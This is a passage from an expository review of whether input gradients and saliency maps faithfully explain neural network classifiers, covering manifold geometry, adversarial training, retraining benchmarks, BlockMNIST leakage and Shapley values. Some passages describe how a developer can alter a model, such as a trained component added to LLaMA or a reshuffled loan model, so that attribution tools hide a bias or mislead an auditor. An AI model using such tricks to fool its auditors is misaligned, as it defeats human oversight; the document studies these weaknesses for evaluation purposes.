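$$\lVert \nabla f \rVert^2 = \lVert P \nabla f \rVert^2 + \lVert P^\perp \nabla f \rVert^2 .$$

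Reducing the normal part of the gradient doesn't change the cross-entropy loss on the data, but reducing the tangent part eventually raises it, because a classifier needs some slope along the manifold to tell the classes apart. This argument extends the reasoning about weight decay in the linear model to deep networks. Proponents of this view acknowledge that it isn't a rigorous proof, and a real network may be unable to change one part without affecting the other.

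### What the best possible classifier would look like

They also argue that the gradient of a Bayes-optimal classifier, one that knows the true probability of every class, lies on a "signal manifold". They divide each image into a signal, such as a cat or a dog, and a distractor, such as a background that is statistically independent of the label. The gradient of the optimal log-probability is

$$\nabla \log p(i \mid x) = \nabla \log p(x \mid i) - \sum_j p(j \mid x)\, \nabla \log p(x \mid j) .$$

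If the background contributes the same term to every class's density gradient, that term cancels, and the gradient is zero on the background.

But independence from the label isn't enough to guarantee this. Suppose one pixel shows an object, and its value is the class (+1 or −1) plus the brightness of the lighting and a little noise. A second pixel shows only the lighting. The second pixel is independent of the class, so it counts as a distractor, but the best classifier subtracts it from the first, so the classifier's gradient is equally large at both pixels. The theorem requires the stronger assumption that the background reveals nothing more about the class once the object's pixels are known. The example also refutes the paper's claim that a linear model must give zero weight to an input uncorrelated with the label.

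Another difficulty is that the true class probabilities are undefined off the manifold, where no data occur. Srinivas and colleagues define them there using a noisy version of the data that has a density everywhere. This choice is reasonable, but another could give different normal gradients. So perfect predictions on the data don't guarantee alignment, as the counterexample by Bordt and colleagues showed.

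### Three regimes of robustness

For the main experiment, they trained many 18-layer networks on CIFAR10 with varying amounts of robustness training. The methods were a gradient penalty, a penalty on changes under noise, training on noisy images, and adversarial training. They estimated a 128-dimensional tangent space at each image with an autoencoder and measured how much the output changed under noise of equal length in tangent and normal directions.

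Three regimes emerged, and the pattern was consistent across the training methods.

| Regime | Sensitivity to noise | Accuracy | Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak robustness | Higher off the manifold than along it | High | Noisy |
| Bayes-aligned robustness | Lower off the manifold, nearly unchanged along it | Still high | Closest to the diffusion model's |
| Excessive robustness | Low in both | Falls steeply | Less similar again |

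Accuracy drops when sensitivity along the manifold falls, as expected from the argument about the penalty. In pretrained robust ImageNet networks, gradients also became more similar to a diffusion model's as robustness increased. On ImageNet at 64 by 64 pixels, where the researchers also trained excessively robust networks, the similarity eventually declined.

A network can be robust in the "lower off the manifold" sense while most of its gradient is still normal to the manifold. CIFAR10 images have an estimated 128 tangent directions and 2,944 normal ones. If small tangent and normal noise of equal length change the output equally, only 4% of the gradient's squared length is tangent, the same share as for a random vector. For half of it to be tangent, tangent noise would have to change the output nearly five times as much as normal noise.

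To judge the gradients, the researchers compared them with the score of a diffusion model. They measured similarity with LPIPS, which compares how two pictures activate an older image classifier. High similarity shows that a gradient resembles the gradient of the data's density, but not that it correctly identifies the features used by the classifier it came from. The researchers describe the diffusion score only as a proxy for the optimal classifier's gradient.

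The problem with the CIFAR10 comparison is that it summed the logit gradients over all classes, to match a diffusion model that ignores classes. This sum is the number of classes times the gradient of the average logit. Adding the same function of the input to every logit can set that gradient to anything without changing the predictions. The sum also doesn't match the gradient of the implicit density of inputs, which weights each class by its probability.

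With plain gradient descent, this part comes from applying the frozen average row to trained features, so its resemblance to a diffusion score would show that the features are well structured. The researchers report the same pattern when comparing single-class gradients with a class-conditional diffusion model. That comparison includes the part of the gradient that affects the decision, but it still uses the gradient of a raw logit.

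A further experiment tested relevance more directly by placing the letter "A" above or below each handwritten digit, in the style of BlockMNIST, a dataset that pairs digits with uninformative blocks. The letter was the same in every image, so it was useless for classification. An ordinary network was already more sensitive to noise on the digit than on the letter, and adversarial training widened the gap considerably.

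### Why adversarial training makes maps sparse

Adversarial training also tends to produce sparse maps, with a few large entries and many near zero. A first-order calculation suggests why. If an attacker may change each pixel by at most $\epsilon$, the largest increase in the loss is approximately

$$\max_{|\delta_k| \le \epsilon} \; \delta \cdot \nabla \ell = \epsilon \sum_k \left| \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x_k} \right| .$$

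Training against this attacker therefore resembles adding a penalty on the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. The gradients $(3, 4)$ and $(5, 0)$ have the same Euclidean length, but their sums are 7 and 5, so the penalty favours the sparse one. Training against an attacker limited by the Euclidean length of its change to the input would not favour either gradient.

Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, prove a version of this idea for networks with one hidden layer and two classes. They study a close variant of adversarial training in which the dataset and the network grow while the attack budget and the weight decay shrink at comparable rates. The trained networks then approach, along a subsequence, a classifier that is optimal for the data and, among such classifiers, minimises the average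 of that sum plus a measure of complexity.

The theorem assumes that data can occur everywhere in the region, so the data do not lie on a lower-dimensional manifold and there are no normal directions in which to settle the gradient. Under this assumption, only one function can be optimal for cross-entropy, so the penalty cannot affect which function is selected in the limit. For losses such as the absolute error, more than one function can be optimal where both classes are equally likely, so the penalty can still affect the selection. The theorem is therefore of little use for understanding the limit of cross-entropy, the usual loss, although the penalty can still matter at the attack budgets that engineers use.

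The experiments are stronger evidence for the mechanism than the theorem is. Adversarial training reduced the sum of absolute gradient entries on CIFAR10 and ImageNet, even when the allowed perturbations were small enough to keep accuracy comparable. The maps also became sparser on a measure that ignores the gradient's overall length. Weight decay and training against length-limited attacks had no such effect. Sparsity therefore depends partly on which attack an engineer chose for training, and a blank area in a robust network's map may reflect that choice.

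### What robust maps cost

In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) measured several properties of such maps on the same 1,000 test images for each dataset. ImageNette is a set of ten easily distinguished ImageNet classes. The table shows plain logit gradients before and after adversarial training.

| Ordinary → adversarially trained | FashionMNIST | CIFAR10 | ImageNette |
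|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.9% → 79.9% | 90.9% → 80.5% | 96.3% → 70.8% |
| Sparsity (higher is sparser) | 0.54 → 0.74 | 0.49 → 0.68 | 0.51 → 0.53 |
| Output-side instability (lower is better) | 11.03 → 13.12 | 2.33 → 2.55 | 2.74 → 2.88 |
| Pixel-removal score (higher is better) | 0.22 → 0.21 | 0.20 → 0.23 | 0.13 → 0.13 |

The maps became more stable against noise added to the image, but output-side instability rose on all three datasets. This measure is the ratio of the change in the map to the change in the logits. A robust network's logits change less under the same noise, so the ratio can rise even if the map changes no more than before. Part of the reported increase may therefore come from the smaller change in the logits.

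Blurring an early layer's feature maps during adversarial training recovered some of the stability. On FashionMNIST, for example, the instability fell from 13.12 to 11.77.

Robust training can make maps much more convincing to people without making them much better at finding the pixels that drive the prediction. The pixel-removal score, which comes closest to testing whether a map finds those pixels, barely changed for plain gradients on two of the three datasets. But in a study with 65 graduate students, average agreement that a map gave reason to trust the classification rose from 2.02 to 3.08 on a five-point scale.

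Robust training also lowers accuracy, which means a robust network makes different predictions from an ordinary one. Its gradient map therefore can't explain the ordinary network. Training may determine the gradient, but the result depends on the training method.

### Normal parts in trained language models

Mackey and colleagues provide the most direct test of whether normal components are noise in unmanipulated networks. They restate the extension theorem of Anders and colleagues and generalize it to Jacobians averaged over many inputs. If no direction is tangent to the manifold almost everywhere, an engineer can add any matrix to the average Jacobian without changing the network's outputs on the data. But they stress that the normal component in trained networks isn't arbitrary and call it "highly informative".

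They split the J-lens, which reads words out of a model's intermediate states, into tangent and normal parts. For each input token, they fitted a flat surface to the 128 nearest neighbours of the token's vector and followed the surface's directions through the network to the layer in question. They averaged the Jacobians over 2,000 texts, once with only the tangent parts and once with only the normal parts.

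The 371 test items covered six tasks, such as finding the intermediate result of a calculation or a suitable rhyme. The score for each item was the right word's rank in a vocabulary of roughly 100,000 tokens or more, where lower is better. The table also includes the logit lens, an older method that decodes the intermediate state directly, without a Jacobian.

| Median rank of the right word | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
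|---|---|---|---|
| Full J-lens | 24 | 14 | 5 |
| Tangent parts only | 84 | 125 | 34 |
| Normal parts only | 46 | 13 | 6 |
| Logit lens | 39 | 10 | 6 |

In OLMo and LLaMA, the parts of the J-lens normal to the data did about as well alone as the full J-lens. Pure noise would have ranked the right word tens of thousands of places down the list. These results rule out the strong claim that everything normal to the data is noise, at least for averages over internal states.

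The finding is less striking because the logit lens, which uses no derivatives, matched or beat the normal parts in all three models. These networks add each layer's output to a running total, so the Jacobian from an earlier state to the last one at the same position contains an identity matrix whatever the network has learned. Some of the information in the normal part may come from this design rather than from how training shaped behaviour off the manifold.

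Mackey and colleagues also ran the test with the exact Jacobian at each position, without averaging over texts. They applied it to the tangent or the normal part of the state. This amounts to Gradient times Input with a projected gradient, so it is closer to a saliency map. The figures below are averages of the six tasks' median ranks, so they aren't comparable with those above.

| Average of median ranks, exact Jacobian | Qwen-2.5 7B | OLMo-2 7B | LLaMA-3.2 3B |
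|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | 466 | 461 | 187 |
| Tangent part | 616 | 590 | 369 |
| Normal part | 2,970 | 871 | 572 |

Here the tangent part did better than the normal part in every model. One reason is that the states lie largely in their tangent spaces, so the normal part contains less of each state. The averaged J-lens gave a similar result when the researchers projected only the state, not the Jacobian. In Qwen, the tangent part of the state had an average rank of 137, compared with 462 for the whole state and 9,609 for the normal part.

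The normal part's advantage in the averaged test also depends on how the test is run. Using more texts noticeably improved the tangent version for Qwen, so some of its deficit may come from noisy estimates. Rescaling LLaMA's activations by how much they vary, which changes what counts as "perpendicular", worsened the tangent version's average rank from 93 to 266 and improved the normal version's from 33 to 23.

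For image classifiers, the normal part of the gradient may also contain information that tangent-space projection removes, but no experiment on internal states can establish how much. The amount probably depends on the data, since the gradient angles in the DNA networks were close to random.

An engineer can still overwrite the normal part of a gradient, whatever information it contains. For a sentence about fruit flies liking a banana, Mackey and colleagues added a small trained component to LLaMA after its sixteenth layer. The J-lens then ranked "toaster" first and "banana" 83rd, while the model's most likely continuation stayed the same. An auditor could reasonably use the normal part as evidence about an ordinarily trained network, but not about one whose developer had a reason to disguise it.

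## Whether gradients point to the features a classifier uses on a given input

Even when training leaves a network with an orderly gradient, the largest entries of that gradient may not mark the pixels the network relies on. Most uses of saliency maps rest on the assumption that input coordinates with a larger gradient, in absolute value, matter more to the prediction than coordinates with a smaller one. Shah, Jain and Netrapalli (2021), in *Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?*, tested this assumption on classifiers that nobody had manipulated, using the gradient of the predicted class's logit.

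### Keeping the top or the bottom pixels

The remove-and-retrain benchmark, or ROAR, removes the highest-ranked pixels from images and trains a new classifier on the result. The original classifier has never seen images with missing pixels and may fail on them for that reason alone. When Sara Hooker and colleagues introduced ROAR in 2019, plain gradients did no better than a random ranking of the pixels.

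Shah and colleagues turned ROAR into a comparison between the two ends of the ranking, which they call DiffROAR:

1. Train a classifier on the original images.
2. In every training and test image, rank the pixels by the size of their gradients.
3. Make two new datasets. One keeps only the $k$% of pixels with the largest gradients in each image, and the other keeps only the $k$% with the smallest. All other pixels become zero.
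4. Train a new network of the same design on each dataset and measure its accuracy on test images masked in the same way.
5. Subtract the accuracies:

$$\text{DiffROAR}(k) = \text{accuracy}(\text{top } k\%) - \text{accuracy}(\text{bottom } k\%).$$

If the new networks reach 60% with the top pixels and 50% with the bottom ones, the score is 10 percentage points. A random ranking scores zero on average. A negative score means that the pixels with the smallest gradients were more useful for recognising the class.

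The results for each value of $k$, from 5% to 100%, are averages of five runs. SVHN contains photographs of house numbers, and ImageNet-10 groups 80,000 ImageNet photographs into ten broad classes.

| Dataset | Network | Ordinary training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Two hidden layers | Positive for every $k$ below 100% | Positive, and considerably higher |
| FashionMNIST | Two hidden layers | No better than random for most $k$ | Positive |
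| CIFAR10 | ResNet50 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |
| ImageNet-10 | ResNet18 | Negative for $k$ below about 40% | Positive |

On SVHN with 10% of the pixels kept, the robust networks scored roughly 10 to 30 points higher than the ordinary one. Allowing larger perturbations during adversarial training raised the scores on all four datasets.

Shah and colleagues say that ordinary ResNets "grossly violate" the assumption. Their results for other architectures are milder, and for most of these the ranking was nearly uninformative but not reversed. With 20% of the pixels kept on CIFAR10, ordinary training gave about −5 points for DenseNet121, 2 for InceptionV3 and 1 for VGG11, compared with about 15 for robust versions.

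A common shift can't explain the negative scores, because the ResNets also scored below zero for small $k$ with loss gradients, which no common shift can alter. Leftover noise from the random starting weights is also an unlikely cause, because on all four datasets the gradients after training were at least ten times larger than the gradients before training and uncorrelated with them.

### What retraining measures

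DiffROAR compares how much information two sets of pixels hold about the class, not how much the first classifier used them. Suppose every image contains two copies of the same feature and the classifier uses only the left one. A correct ranking puts the left copy at the top and the right copy at the bottom, so both new networks do equally well and the score is zero. If the classifier uses a weak feature and ignores a better one, a correct ranking can even get a negative score.

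Shah and colleagues acknowledge that the test assumes the new networks learn the same features as the original. They cite evidence that networks of the same design tend to learn similar features, but they don't regard the test as conclusive. According to *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), ROAR rewards low mutual information between the modified image and the class. The original classifier affects that quantity only by influencing which pixels are modified.

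Retraining also lets the new network learn from the pattern of deletions. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good map selects the object's pixels. Deleting them leaves a hole where the object was, and a new classifier can get the right answer from the hole's position.

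To measure this on CIFAR10, they trained a network on the masks alone, which mark the selected pixels but omit their values. It reached almost 80% accuracy with masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, compared with 85% for a network trained on the full images.

They trace the problem with an identity from information theory. Let $x'$ be the damaged image, $M$ the mask and $C$ the class, and let $I$ stand for mutual information, the amount that one quantity reveals about another. Then

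$$I(x'; C) = I(x'; C \mid M) + I(M; C) - I(M; C \mid x').$$

The left side limits how accurate a retrained classifier can be. The first term on the right is the information in the remaining pixel values, which the test is meant to measure, and the second is the information in the mask. The last term could offset the second, but it is zero if the damaged image reveals the mask exactly. The image nearly does this when all deleted pixels get the same value.

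Their remedy, ROAD, fills each deleted pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours plus a little noise, which makes the deletions hard to detect. The researchers ranked eight attribution methods twice, once deleting the most important pixels first and once the least important. The correlation between the two rankings was −0.01 with a fixed fill value and 0.61 with the new fill. Retraining hardly changed the rankings once the new fill was used, so ROAD omits it. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes another alternative, Eval-X, which trains one new classifier on images with random pixels masked.

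Shah and colleagues argue that the fill can't affect their results because they treat every class alike, and they got the same CIFAR10 results with random noise in place of zeros. Neither point rules out a leak, because the mask still differs from image to image and a patch of random noise is easy to spot. At $k = 50$% the two masks are opposites and reveal the same information, but the negative scores occur at smaller $k$, where one mask can reveal more than the other. The leak could also raise the scores of robust networks, if their largest gradients trace the object's outline. Rong and colleagues tested Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, not plain gradients, so their figures don't show how large the effect is in DiffROAR.

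Testing the original network on masked images avoids relying on a second network. Shah and colleagues found that ordinary ResNets still failed this test and robust ones still passed, but the ordinary fully connected networks passed too. They attribute the results being less consistent than with retraining to the unfamiliar look of the masked images.

A common test of this kind uses insertion and deletion curves, which track the output as features are added or removed in order of importance. Møller, Ibragimov and Igel (2026), in *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness*, report that in earlier work gradient methods were fast but usually scored poorly on these curves, especially for convolutional networks. Their own method learns to produce maps that score well on the curves.

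### A dataset with a known answer

Shah and colleagues see the lack of a known right answer as a key shortcoming of retraining tests, so they built BlockMNIST, a dataset where the right answer is known. Each image consists of two blocks of 28 by 28 pixels, stacked in random order. One block contains a handwritten 0 or 1, which determines the class. The other contains a square with lines across it, which appears in every image and carries no information about the class.

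Ordinary and robust networks both reached 99.99% accuracy, and blacking out the uninformative block changed almost none of their predictions. A map of the features they used should therefore highlight only the digit. The robust networks' gradients did, but the ordinary networks' gradients highlighted both blocks.

In a control dataset, BlockMNIST-Top, the digit is always in the top block. The gradients of ordinary networks trained on it highlighted only the digit. Shah and colleagues conclude that a gradient can highlight places where other images have their digit, even if the image being classified has nothing informative there. They call this feature leakage. They found the same pattern when the networks had to distinguish 2 from 4, 3 from 7, or all ten digits.

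Convolutional networks trained with the digit on top had an accuracy of only about 55% when it was at the bottom, even though they apply the same filters at every position. They had learned to rely on the upper block, which explains why their gradients were small in the lower block.

The attribution methods Integrated Gradients, SmoothGrad, Guided Backpropagation and LRP also highlighted both blocks in ordinary networks. So did occlusion, which covers one patch of the image at a time and records the change in the output. Occlusion uses no gradients, so its result suggests that the logits respond to changes in the uninformative block, even though blacking out the whole block almost never changes the predicted class.

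In the similar experiment with the letter "A", an ordinary network already responded less to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, so leakage varies in degree.

### How an accurate classifier can leak

Shah and colleagues also prove that leakage can occur in a simplified version of BlockMNIST. An input consists of $d$ blocks of numbers and has a label $y$ of 1 or −1. One block, chosen at random from the first half, contains $y$ times a fixed pattern plus a little noise. The other blocks, including all of the second half, contain only noise.

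The theorem concerns networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and infinite width. If the noise is small enough, there is a max-margin classifier whose loss gradient, at every input, has the same nonzero length on each block in the first half and is zero on each block in the second half. The gradient therefore shows where the pattern can appear, but not where it appears in a given input.

Their smallest example has ten coordinates and no noise. Each input has a 1 or a −1 in one of the first five coordinates and zeros everywhere else. Apart from a constant factor, the classifier in the proof computes

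$$F(x) = \tfrac12\big[\max(0,\, s + 1) - \max(0,\, 1 - s)\big], \qquad s = x_1 + \dots + x_5 .$$

For $s$ between −1 and 1, this is $s$, so $F$ equals the label for every input in the dataset. $F$ depends only on the sum, so it responds equally to all five coordinates.

For adversarial training, Shah and colleagues conjecture a different solution, which they couldn't prove to be a max-margin one. Rescaled in the same way, it is

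$$G(x) = \tfrac12 \sum_{i=1}^{5} \big[\max(0,\, 3x_i - 1) - \max(0,\, -3x_i - 1)\big].$$

A coordinate affects $G$ only when its size exceeds one third, so at an input from the dataset, the gradient of $G$ is nonzero only in the coordinate that holds the signal.

$F$ and $G$ give the same score to each of the ten possible inputs, so no one could tell them apart with any amount of data of this kind. The inputs are isolated points, as with one-hot DNA letters, so the scores at those points don't constrain any part of the gradient. The gradient then depends on how the network was trained. In the experiments, all the networks were 100% accurate, but ordinary networks with 10,000 hidden units spread their gradient evenly over the first five coordinates, while robust ones concentrated it on the signal.

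The theorem proves only that a leaking max-margin classifier exists. Earlier theory shows that gradient descent on such a network leads to a max-margin classifier if it converges, but there may be several, and the theorem doesn't prove that training leads to this one. The evidence that networks leak when trained in practice comes from the experiments.

### Whether leakage is an error

One can argue that the highlight on the uninformative block is correct. The digit could have been there, so the network has to respond to a digit in either place, and drawing part of one in that block might well change the output. Shah and colleagues accept that this seems natural in hindsight. But they object that people use these maps to find what mattered in the image in front of them, and would conclude that the uninformative block had influenced the prediction.

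The dispute is partly about the two meanings of "important" in the investment example. On BlockMNIST, a gradient can correctly measure how sensitive the output is to each pixel and still mislead someone who wants to know how much each pixel contributed to the output.

But a gradient doesn't reliably predict what a digit in the other block would do either, because it describes only small changes. The table starts from an input with a 1 in the first coordinate and zeros elsewhere.

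| Change to the input | $F$ | $G$ |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 |
| Second coordinate becomes −0.2 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Second coordinate becomes −1 | 0 | 0 |
| First coordinate becomes 0 | 0 | 0 |

A full opposite signal in the second coordinate cancels the score in both functions, but only the gradient of $F$ even partly indicates this. If robust networks resemble $G$, their cleaner maps come closer to showing what contributed to this prediction, but they leave out places where a larger change would matter just as much.

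Gradient times Input gives a score only to the signal if empty coordinates are coded as zero, because it multiplies each coordinate's gradient by its value. Suppose instead that an empty coordinate holds 0.5 and the signal adds 1 or −1 to it, with $F$ adjusted to match. At the input $(1.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5)$, leaving out the five coordinates that never matter, a slope of 1 everywhere gives the signal a score of 1.5 and each of the other four coordinates a score of 0.5. The empty coordinates then total 2, more than the signal. The uninformative block in BlockMNIST has the same problem, since its lines aren't black and so have nonzero pixel values.

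Integrated Gradients would correctly identify the signal here with a baseline of 0.5 in every coordinate, because only the signal differs from that baseline. Choosing such a baseline for a photograph would require knowing what each part of the picture would look like with nothing informative in it.

### Networks built by hand

On real photographs nobody knows which features a network uses, and it may have found a shortcut that no person would think of. *How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) gives this as the reason for testing on coloured shapes pasted onto busy backgrounds. Even these tests assume that the network relies on the shape alone. *xaitimesynth* (2026), a software package that makes similar datasets for time series, mentions the criticism that such tests may not reflect what the model has learned.

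*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) avoids the assumption by setting the weights of small networks by hand. It defines the right attribution by replacing features with a reference value, usually zero. It also trains ordinary networks on the same tasks. The table shows the mean squared error of the attributions.

| Task | Gradient times Input, hand-built | Gradient times Input, trained | Integrated Gradients, hand-built | Integrated Gradients, trained |
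|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 0.000 | 0.006 | 0.000 | 0.003 |
| A value of zero that matters | 11.899 | 0.953 | 0.000 | 0.345 |
| Logical AND | 0.094 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.044 |
| Logical OR | 3.287 | 0.066 | 0.000 | 0.034 |

The second task shows that Gradient times Input gives a feature a score of zero whenever its value is zero, which would matter if a heart rate of zero signalled an emergency. The OR results are more relevant to whether a network's predictions determine its gradient. The hand-built and trained networks gave almost identical outputs, but the error was about 50 times larger for the hand-built ones. Since the right answer was the same for both, their gradients must have differed greatly. The inputs were again isolated points, with each entry either 1 or −1.

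In another of these networks, some features only shift all the logits equally. DeepLIFT wrongly gave these features importance when applied to a raw logit, with an error of 0.99. Normalising the scores across the classes, as DeepLIFT's designers recommend, reduced the error to zero.

Lee and colleagues also trained image classifiers to recognise shapes on textured backgrounds. When every shape appeared equally often on every background, Gradient times Input put 96% of the attribution inside the shape for a convolutional network and 71% for a vision transformer, a network that compares patches across the whole image. When the background helped to predict the class, these figures fell to 50% and 58%. The maps therefore reflected a change in what the networks had learned. It is harder to tell whether the transformer's 71% means that its map was worse or that it really used the background.

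### When the yardstick is itself a gradient

Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, distinguish the features that determine the label in the data from the features that influence the model. They measure influence on the model by changing the input and recording how the output changes. Their results for plain gradients range from chance level to nearly perfect.

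The poor result comes from silhouettes of computer-drawn birds. The researchers removed one part at a time, such as the beak or the wings, and used the resulting change in the output as the true importance of every pixel in that part. On a measure of how well a map separates important from unimportant pixels, plain gradients scored 0.500, the same as a random map, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.510. LIME, which fits a simple model to the effects of hiding whole regions, scored 0.932. Much of its lead probably comes from dividing the picture into regions first, which separates the bird from the background. On a second measure, which compares the amounts of importance, no method exceeded 0.38 out of 1, and LIME came last with 0.29.

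The good result for plain gradients comes from a network with three numerical inputs, where they scored 0.980 on the second measure. The next best method scored 0.784, and Integrated Gradients scored 0.642. But the researchers defined a feature's true importance as the change in the output when the feature falls by 0.01. For a smooth function, that change is almost exactly 0.01 times the slope, so the test compares the gradient with a close approximation of itself.

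The two experiments differ in many ways, including the type of network, but the contrast in their results is what one would expect if gradients describe the effects of small changes well and the effect of removing a whole wing badly. For its nonlinear datasets, *AGOP-IxG* (2026) also uses a gradient to define true importance, as Gradient times Input applied to the function that generated the labels. A good score on such a benchmark does not necessarily settle the question that BlockMNIST raised.

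### Finding a watermark

Attribution can be used to discover that a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, such as a photographer's watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested this use with photographs of cats and dogs. In one training set, a translucent watermark appeared on 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats, so it helped to predict the class. In another it appeared on half of each, and in a third it never appeared. They tested Integrated Gradients, the related Gradient SHAP, Deconvolution and two versions of LRP, but not plain gradients.

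When the test image contained the watermark, the watermark's area received about twice the average importance, whichever set the network was trained on. The area received about average importance when the watermark was absent. Depending on the method, the presence of the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's importance, while whether the watermark had predicted the class or been evenly balanced in training explained only 2% to 3%.

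Some of the importance assigned to the watermark may be correct. Clark and colleagues point out that a good classifier may have to take account of an uninformative watermark to subtract it from the picture underneath, as with the pixel that records only the lighting. A network that never saw a watermark in training may also react to one.

The researchers then recoded the images so that darker pixels had larger numbers, which left the pictures unchanged. With Gradient SHAP and one version of LRP, the watermark now reduced the area's importance instead of raising it. Integrated Gradients showed the same reversal for networks whose training images included watermarks. Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP multiply a gradient by the difference between the input and a baseline, so how brightness is coded affects them directly. A plain gradient has no such factor, so these results are weaker evidence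 against it.

For all five methods, though, the maps hardly distinguished networks that used the watermark to recognise dogs from networks that didn't. Testing the networks on images where the watermark was equally common on cats and dogs did reveal the difference. Networks trained with the misleading watermark scored 0.79 on these images, compared with 0.92 on images like those they were trained on, while networks trained on balanced watermarks scored 0.89 on both sets (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

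## Whether a gradient should answer for the whole function or for the predictions

Clark and colleagues could tell which networks relied on the watermark by running them on new images, but not by looking at their attribution maps. Much of the disagreement about input gradients is over what an explanation should describe. Some researchers want it to describe the function a network computes at every possible input, while others want it to describe the network's predictions on inputs that could really occur.

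### The case for the whole function

A correctly computed gradient is an exact fact about a function. If two classifiers agree on every realistic photograph but have different gradients there, they are different functions, because their outputs differ at some nearby inputs. On this view, the extension theorem of Anders and colleagues describes pairs of different models whose gradients correctly reflect the difference, so it doesn't expose a fault in gradients.

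The difference can matter once a model is in use, because its inputs may no longer resemble the training data. Hospitals replace their scanners, governments change tax rules, and attackers look for inputs unlike those used in training. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) argues that users and regulators may want to know how a deployed model behaves in a wide range of hypothetical cases, including cases off the data manifold.

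However, a gradient describes a function at only one point, so someone who worries about unusual inputs also needs to know that the gradient is stable. Günther and colleagues show that a gradient is informative if it is stable around the input in question, even if the function isn't smooth everywhere.

This defence doesn't work for a common shift. Suppose a bank's loan model had two free logits, $0.9 \times \text{gender} + 0.1 \times \text{income}$ for granting the loan and 0 for refusing it. Subtracting $0.9 \times \text{gender}$ from both would remove gender from the "grant" logit, but every application, however strange, would get the same probabilities as before. The change therefore wouldn't show up under a new tax rule, and an attacker couldn't exploit it. The new gradient still describes the logit exactly, but that matters only to someone who uses the logit for something besides the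 probabilities, as Grathwohl and colleagues did when they stored a density in it.

Researchers still explain single logits. *An interpretable TimeMIL framework for fNIRS* uses optical brain recordings to tell schizophrenia from bipolar disorder. It applies Integrated Gradients and Gradient SHAP to one class's logit to reduce the coupling that softmax introduces between classes. But a differential diagnosis needs that coupling, because it is the comparison with the other classes. The study also treats agreement between the two methods as a reason for more confidence, but a shift common to all logits would affect both methods' scores, so their agreement can't rule one out.

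### Changing one entry on a loan application

The loan models of Anders and colleagues test both views. Each model's score is the log-odds of getting the loan. The altered model adds to the original score a large multiple of a quantity that is zero for every real applicant. The table shows how the score changes for a woman with an income of 0.5 and taxes of 0.2.

| Change | Original model | Altered model |
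|---|---|---|
| None | −0.85 | −0.85 |
| Gender switched | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Income up by 0.1, taxes up by 0.04 | −0.84 | −0.84 |
| Income up by 0.1, taxes unchanged | −0.84 | 39.16 |
| Tax rate raised from 40% to 41% | −0.85 | −5.85 |

The last two rows support the defence. If the tax rate rose by one percentage point, the altered model would cut this woman's probability of a loan from 30% to 0.3%, and a man with the same finances would see his fall from 72% to 1.7%. Applicants could also exploit the model, since under-reporting taxes by 0.0018 would raise the score by 1.8, as much as switching gender does. The huge weights on income and taxes correctly reflect this sensitivity to small changes.

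But a woman who asks why the bank refused her wants to know about her own application under the existing tax rule. The relevant facts are in the first three rows, which are the same for both models. Switching her gender raises her log-odds of approval by 1.8 and takes her probability above one half. The bar chart of the altered weights makes this hard to see because the weights on income and taxes are much larger than the weight on gender.

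An auditor can intervene directly by changing a feature, running the model again and comparing the outputs. This works for gender because a man with the same income and taxes is a realistic applicant. But if the bank has moved the weight from gender to the applicant's title, switching gender alone creates a man with the title "Ms" and leaves the output unchanged. Switching both entries raises the log-odds by 1.8 again. The auditor has to know something about the applicants as well as the model to know which entries to change together.

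*Explaining the Model and Feature Dependencies by Decomposition of the Shapley Value* (2023) describes the same weakness in attribution methods that change features independently. These methods run the model on inputs that don't represent the data, and a dishonest developer can use this to hide a bias.

### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) discusses this dispute for Shapley values, which come from game theory. A feature's Shapley value is the average change in the output when that feature is revealed, taken over every possible order of revealing the input's features one at a time. Computing it requires filling in the features that are still hidden. Interventional Shapley values fill them in from the data at large, regardless of the features already revealed. Observational Shapley values use only values that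 fit the revealed features.

For a linear model, the interventional value of feature $k$ is $\beta_k (x_k - \mu_k)$, where $\beta_k$ is the feature's weight and $\mu_k$ is its average. Suppose half of the loan applicants are women, gender is unrelated to income, average income is 0.4, and average taxes are 0.16. The woman in the example then gets these values.

| | Gender | Income | Taxes |
|---|---|---|---|
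| Interventional, original model | −0.9 | 0.01 | 0 |
| Interventional, altered model | −0.9 | 40.01 | −40 |
| Observational, either model | −0.9 | 0.005 | 0.005 |

The observational values depend only on predictions for realistic applicants, so they are the same for both models. Income and taxes determine each other, so whichever comes first gets the whole 0.01, and averaging over the orders splits it equally. Unlike tangent-space projection, this split doesn't depend on the units. But it assigns half to taxes even in the original model, which doesn't use them.

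Günther and colleagues prove a stronger result about interventional Shapley values for two features that are always equal. They consider models that are constant on each square of a grid and have an average output of zero. If someone already knows such a model's prediction at one input, the Shapley values at that input give them no further information about its predictions on real data. Those values depend on the model's outputs in squares that contain no data, and those outputs can be anything.

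Chen and colleagues argue that the right choice depends on the use, and for loans they prefer interventional values. They trained a logistic regression on real loans to predict default, ranked each applicant's features, and set them to their averages one by one, starting from the top. The predicted risk fell much faster with the interventional ranking. But the test almost guarantees this result, because the interventional value of feature $k$, $\beta_k (x_k - \mu_k)$, is exactly how much the log-odds fall when that feature moves to its average. The test also assumes that applicants can change each feature separately. Advice based on the altered loan model would in effect be for the woman to pay less tax on the same income, which she can't lawfully do.

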